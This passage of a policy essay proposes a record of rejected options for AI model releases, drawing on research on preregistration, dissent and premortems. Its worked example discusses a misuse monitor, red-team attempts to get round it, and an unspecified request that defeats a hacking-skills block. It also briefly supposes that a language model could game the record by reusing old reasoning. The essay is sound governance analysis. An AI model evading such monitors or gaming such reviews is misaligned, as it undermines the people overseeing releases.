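Preregistration in science is a similar device. Researchers file a dated plan before they collect data, so that readers can later check whether the question or the analysis changed to suit the results. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. Many plans were too vague to limit what researchers did later. There were signs of less p-hacking when researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan.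 In a record of rejected options, an entry that reads "we will consider staged access" would probably be as useless as those vague plans. The entry needs to state who would get access, for how long and at what estimated risk.

People also depart from their plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles, nearly all about medical research. It estimated that at least one main outcome differed between the plan and the publication in 29% to 37% of studies, though some authors may have disclosed the change. The record was worse in sports science, where Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that 93 of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none.

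Even so, preregistration may have done some good there. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45.5% of the preregistered papers and 56.7% of the others, a difference Bennett and colleagues call negligible. But hypotheses failed outright almost twice as often in the preregistered papers (28.4% against 14.8%). This suggests that some researchers became more willing to report a failure, though more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

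Somebody has to compare the plan with the final version, and supplying the plan may not be enough. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies between the registered plan and the published paper. Registered reports, in which a journal has the plan reviewed before the researchers collect any data, look more promising. According to *Preregistration in practice*, one comparison in psychology found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Part of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be a reviewer who approves the list of options before the main test results arrive.

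Changes recorded in the log should not count against the developer. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* points out that departing from a plan can improve a study if the researchers disclose the departure. Only 28% of the papers in its small sample either kept to their plan or disclosed every departure.

### Disagreement that somebody means

The security engineer still thinks general release is a mistake and estimates the risk at 7%. The company should keep her argument in her own words, next to its reply.

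If the rules required a dissent in every record, companies would soon appoint someone to supply it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the part. The study tested three versions of the role, varying what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. An earlier study had found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to defend what they already thought. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

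Making the role official has a poor history too. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal devil's advocate for US intelligence. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how the effort failed.

A company should therefore ask which of its staff actually prefer another option. If none do, it should record that and leave the space empty.

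Real disagreement can also do harm. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles and concluded that when top managers disagree about strategy, their relationships suffer and they share information less well. Those disagreements were about a firm's whole direction, and success meant organisational performance, not product safety. The finding is still a reason to keep the procedure short, with one written objection, one written reply and then a decision.

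A premortem can bring out doubts even when nobody dissents. Team members imagine that their plan has failed and write down why. In *The premortem*, Collins describes an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible, and they made better changes to the plan.

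*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, in which imagining failure made people less overconfident about such things as sports predictions and health goals. But they were no more likely to act, and they tended to blame causes outside their control. An AI team might likewise write that "the attackers were unusually skilled", which gives it nothing to act on. If it wrote that "our monitor missed attacks spread over several accounts", it would know what to test. The company could turn reasons like that into conditions for reopening the decision and attach an action to each.

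### One entry in full

Here is the company's complete entry for staged access, as it stood when the chief executive decided on 27 March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option | Vetted users for three months, then everyone |
| Proposed by | A security engineer outside the product team, 2 March |
| Estimates | Risk of 0.5–4%, value of £330 million, three months' delay for most users |
| Best argument for it | The model found 60 serious flaws in widely used software, and the makers have fixed 11. With three more months they could fix most of the rest before attackers get the model. |
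| Reason for rejecting it | At the best estimates, general release is worth £15 million more. The misuse monitor stopped 47 of 50 simulated attacks, so we believe the risk of general release is below 6%. |
| Switching values | A 6% risk from general release, or an attack that costs £2 billion |
| Dissent | The engineer puts the risk at 7%, because testers had only two days to get round the monitor. At 7%, staged access is worth £5 million more. |
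| Reply | Two days was too short. Testers will have ten more days, and we will not launch before they finish. |
| Changes since 2 March | On 12 March we raised the value from £310 million to £330 million, after a trial showed that vetting takes a week and not a month. This lowered the first switching value from 10% to 6%. |
| What would reopen the decision | Before launch: the monitor stops fewer than 45 of 50 attacks in the new tests. After launch: more than two confirmed attacks get past it in a week. In that case we will limit access to vetted users within 24 hours. |

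The change on 12 March may be the most informative line in the record. Under the first estimate, staged access had a switching value above the company's whole range, so it looked like a weak option. After a short trial of the vetting process, it looked like a close rival. If the company had kept only the final figures, nobody could have seen that its first estimate favoured the product team's plan.

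A reader can still disagree with the decision. The weakest step is the inference from 47 blocked attacks to a risk below 6%, since simulated attackers may be less persistent than real ones. The entry is specific enough for a reviewer to find that step and challenge it.

The condition for reopening the decision after launch works only because the company runs the model on its own computers. If it published the model's parameters, every condition would have to apply before launch.

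### Text carried over from the last model

The writer should check whether each sentence in the record would also have been true of the company's previous model. "The makers have fixed 11 of 60 flaws" applies only to this model, but "Vetting would slow adoption" would be true of any model, so it gives no reason to treat this one differently.

Some old material, such as a description of how the company vets users, will still be accurate. The writer can refer to the earlier record by date and name whoever confirmed that the description still applies. The European Code lets developers do something similar in a Model Report, where they can refer to information they previously gave the AI Office. An earlier conclusion needs more support than a reference. For example, if the company concluded last year that its monitor was adequate, it needs new tests to show that the monitor can handle a better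 hacker.

A writer or a language model can easily cheat the test by putting a new number into an old sentence and leaving the reasoning unchanged, as happened with the mileages in the pipeline assessments. A reviewer can respond by asking what number would have changed the conclusion.

### Which parts rest on evidence?

None of the research on preregistration, dissent and premortems concerned AI releases, so even the best-supported parts of this design rely on results from other settings.

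| Part of the record | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Purpose stated as an outcome | Court rulings and government guidance. It is an inference that this would improve release decisions. |
| An option and a dissent from outside the product team | An experiment on sincere dissent, with contrary evidence about top managers |
| Switching values | Arithmetic and government practice. It is an inference that they would change anyone's mind. |
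| A detailed list, fixed early | Indirect evidence from preregistration, mostly comparisons rather than experiments |
| A reviewer who checks the list before results arrive | Indirect evidence from registered reports |
| A log of changes | Evidence that people often fail to disclose changes. It is an inference that a log would make them do so. |
| Premortem | One favourable experiment with professionals, and four studies in which people took no more action |
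| Conditions for reopening the decision | Inference, though the European Code requires something similar |
| Comparison with the previous model | Inference from the study of pipeline assessments |

### What to publish, and what the lawyers will fear

The company could publish its purpose, the five options, the delay each would cause, broad risk ranges and the main reason for each rejection. It could also say how many people dissented and broadly why. Only reviewers should see the request that defeats the block on hacking skills, the details of the monitor tests, the revenue forecasts and the exact conditions for reopening the decision. Attackers could use those conditions to work out how much misuse they can commit before the company reconsiders the release.

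The European Code lets companies make similar cuts in their public summaries to protect safeguards and commercial information. Barrett and colleagues usefully add that a developer should say when it is withholding evidence and explain the role of that evidence in the argument. The developer could then write in the public version that some requests get around the block and that reviewers have the details.

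They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of a safety case's weakest parts before reading the developer's. The same order would suit this record, with reviewers ranking the five options from the evidence alone before they learn which one the company chose and why.

The company will still fear that victims' lawyers will use the engineer's 7% estimate against it. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* found that about 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would cost them credibility, while about 17% of those who had preregistered said they had met this problem. This is only a mild parallel, because a company facing a lawsuit has much more to lose than a psychologist who departs from a plan.

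Barrett and colleagues suggest that the organisation should act as the author of a safety case, in a culture that does not blame individuals. That would protect the engineer, whom the record could identify by role, but not the company. Legislators could go further and bar victims from using the record in court, while still allowing them to use the underlying emails and test results. This would encourage candour but deprive victims of useful evidence. Alternatively, legislators could penalise companies for leaving out serious options, giving them an incentive more like an agency's under NEPA. Without one of these changes, lawyers at many companies would probably remove most of the useful information from the record.

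### Time, and when one page is enough

Each month of delay costs the company in the example £30 million, so a record that held up the launch for a week would cost about £7 million, almost half the £15 million difference between the two best options. The company can avoid most of this cost by writing the record while its tests are running. Its safety case already requires estimates for general release, so the extra work is in estimating the alternatives.

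The company can also limit that work by starting with rough figures for every option and closely studying only those with a switching value inside or near its range. Staged access deserves the full entry, while two sentences would be enough for the option of no release. *The Green Book* has the same rule, that effort should match a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk.

Few companies would delay every launch for an outside review as long as Barrett and colleagues'. A reviewer who already knows the company could check the list of options in a few days and leave the full review until later.

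A one-page record is enough for a minor update that leaves the model's abilities, access and safeguards unchanged, as long as the company can reverse the update and nobody has proposed another option. The page would give the date, refer to the last full record and name the person who checked that the full record still applies.

The European Code's grounds for updating a Model Report would also be sensible grounds for writing a full record. They include a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident, and new reasons to doubt the original tests. A company that plans to publish a model's parameters should always write a full record.

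Companies would be tempted to call every update minor, so reviewers could pick a few of the one-page records at random each year and ask the engineers who worked on those updates whether anyone had suggested an alternative.
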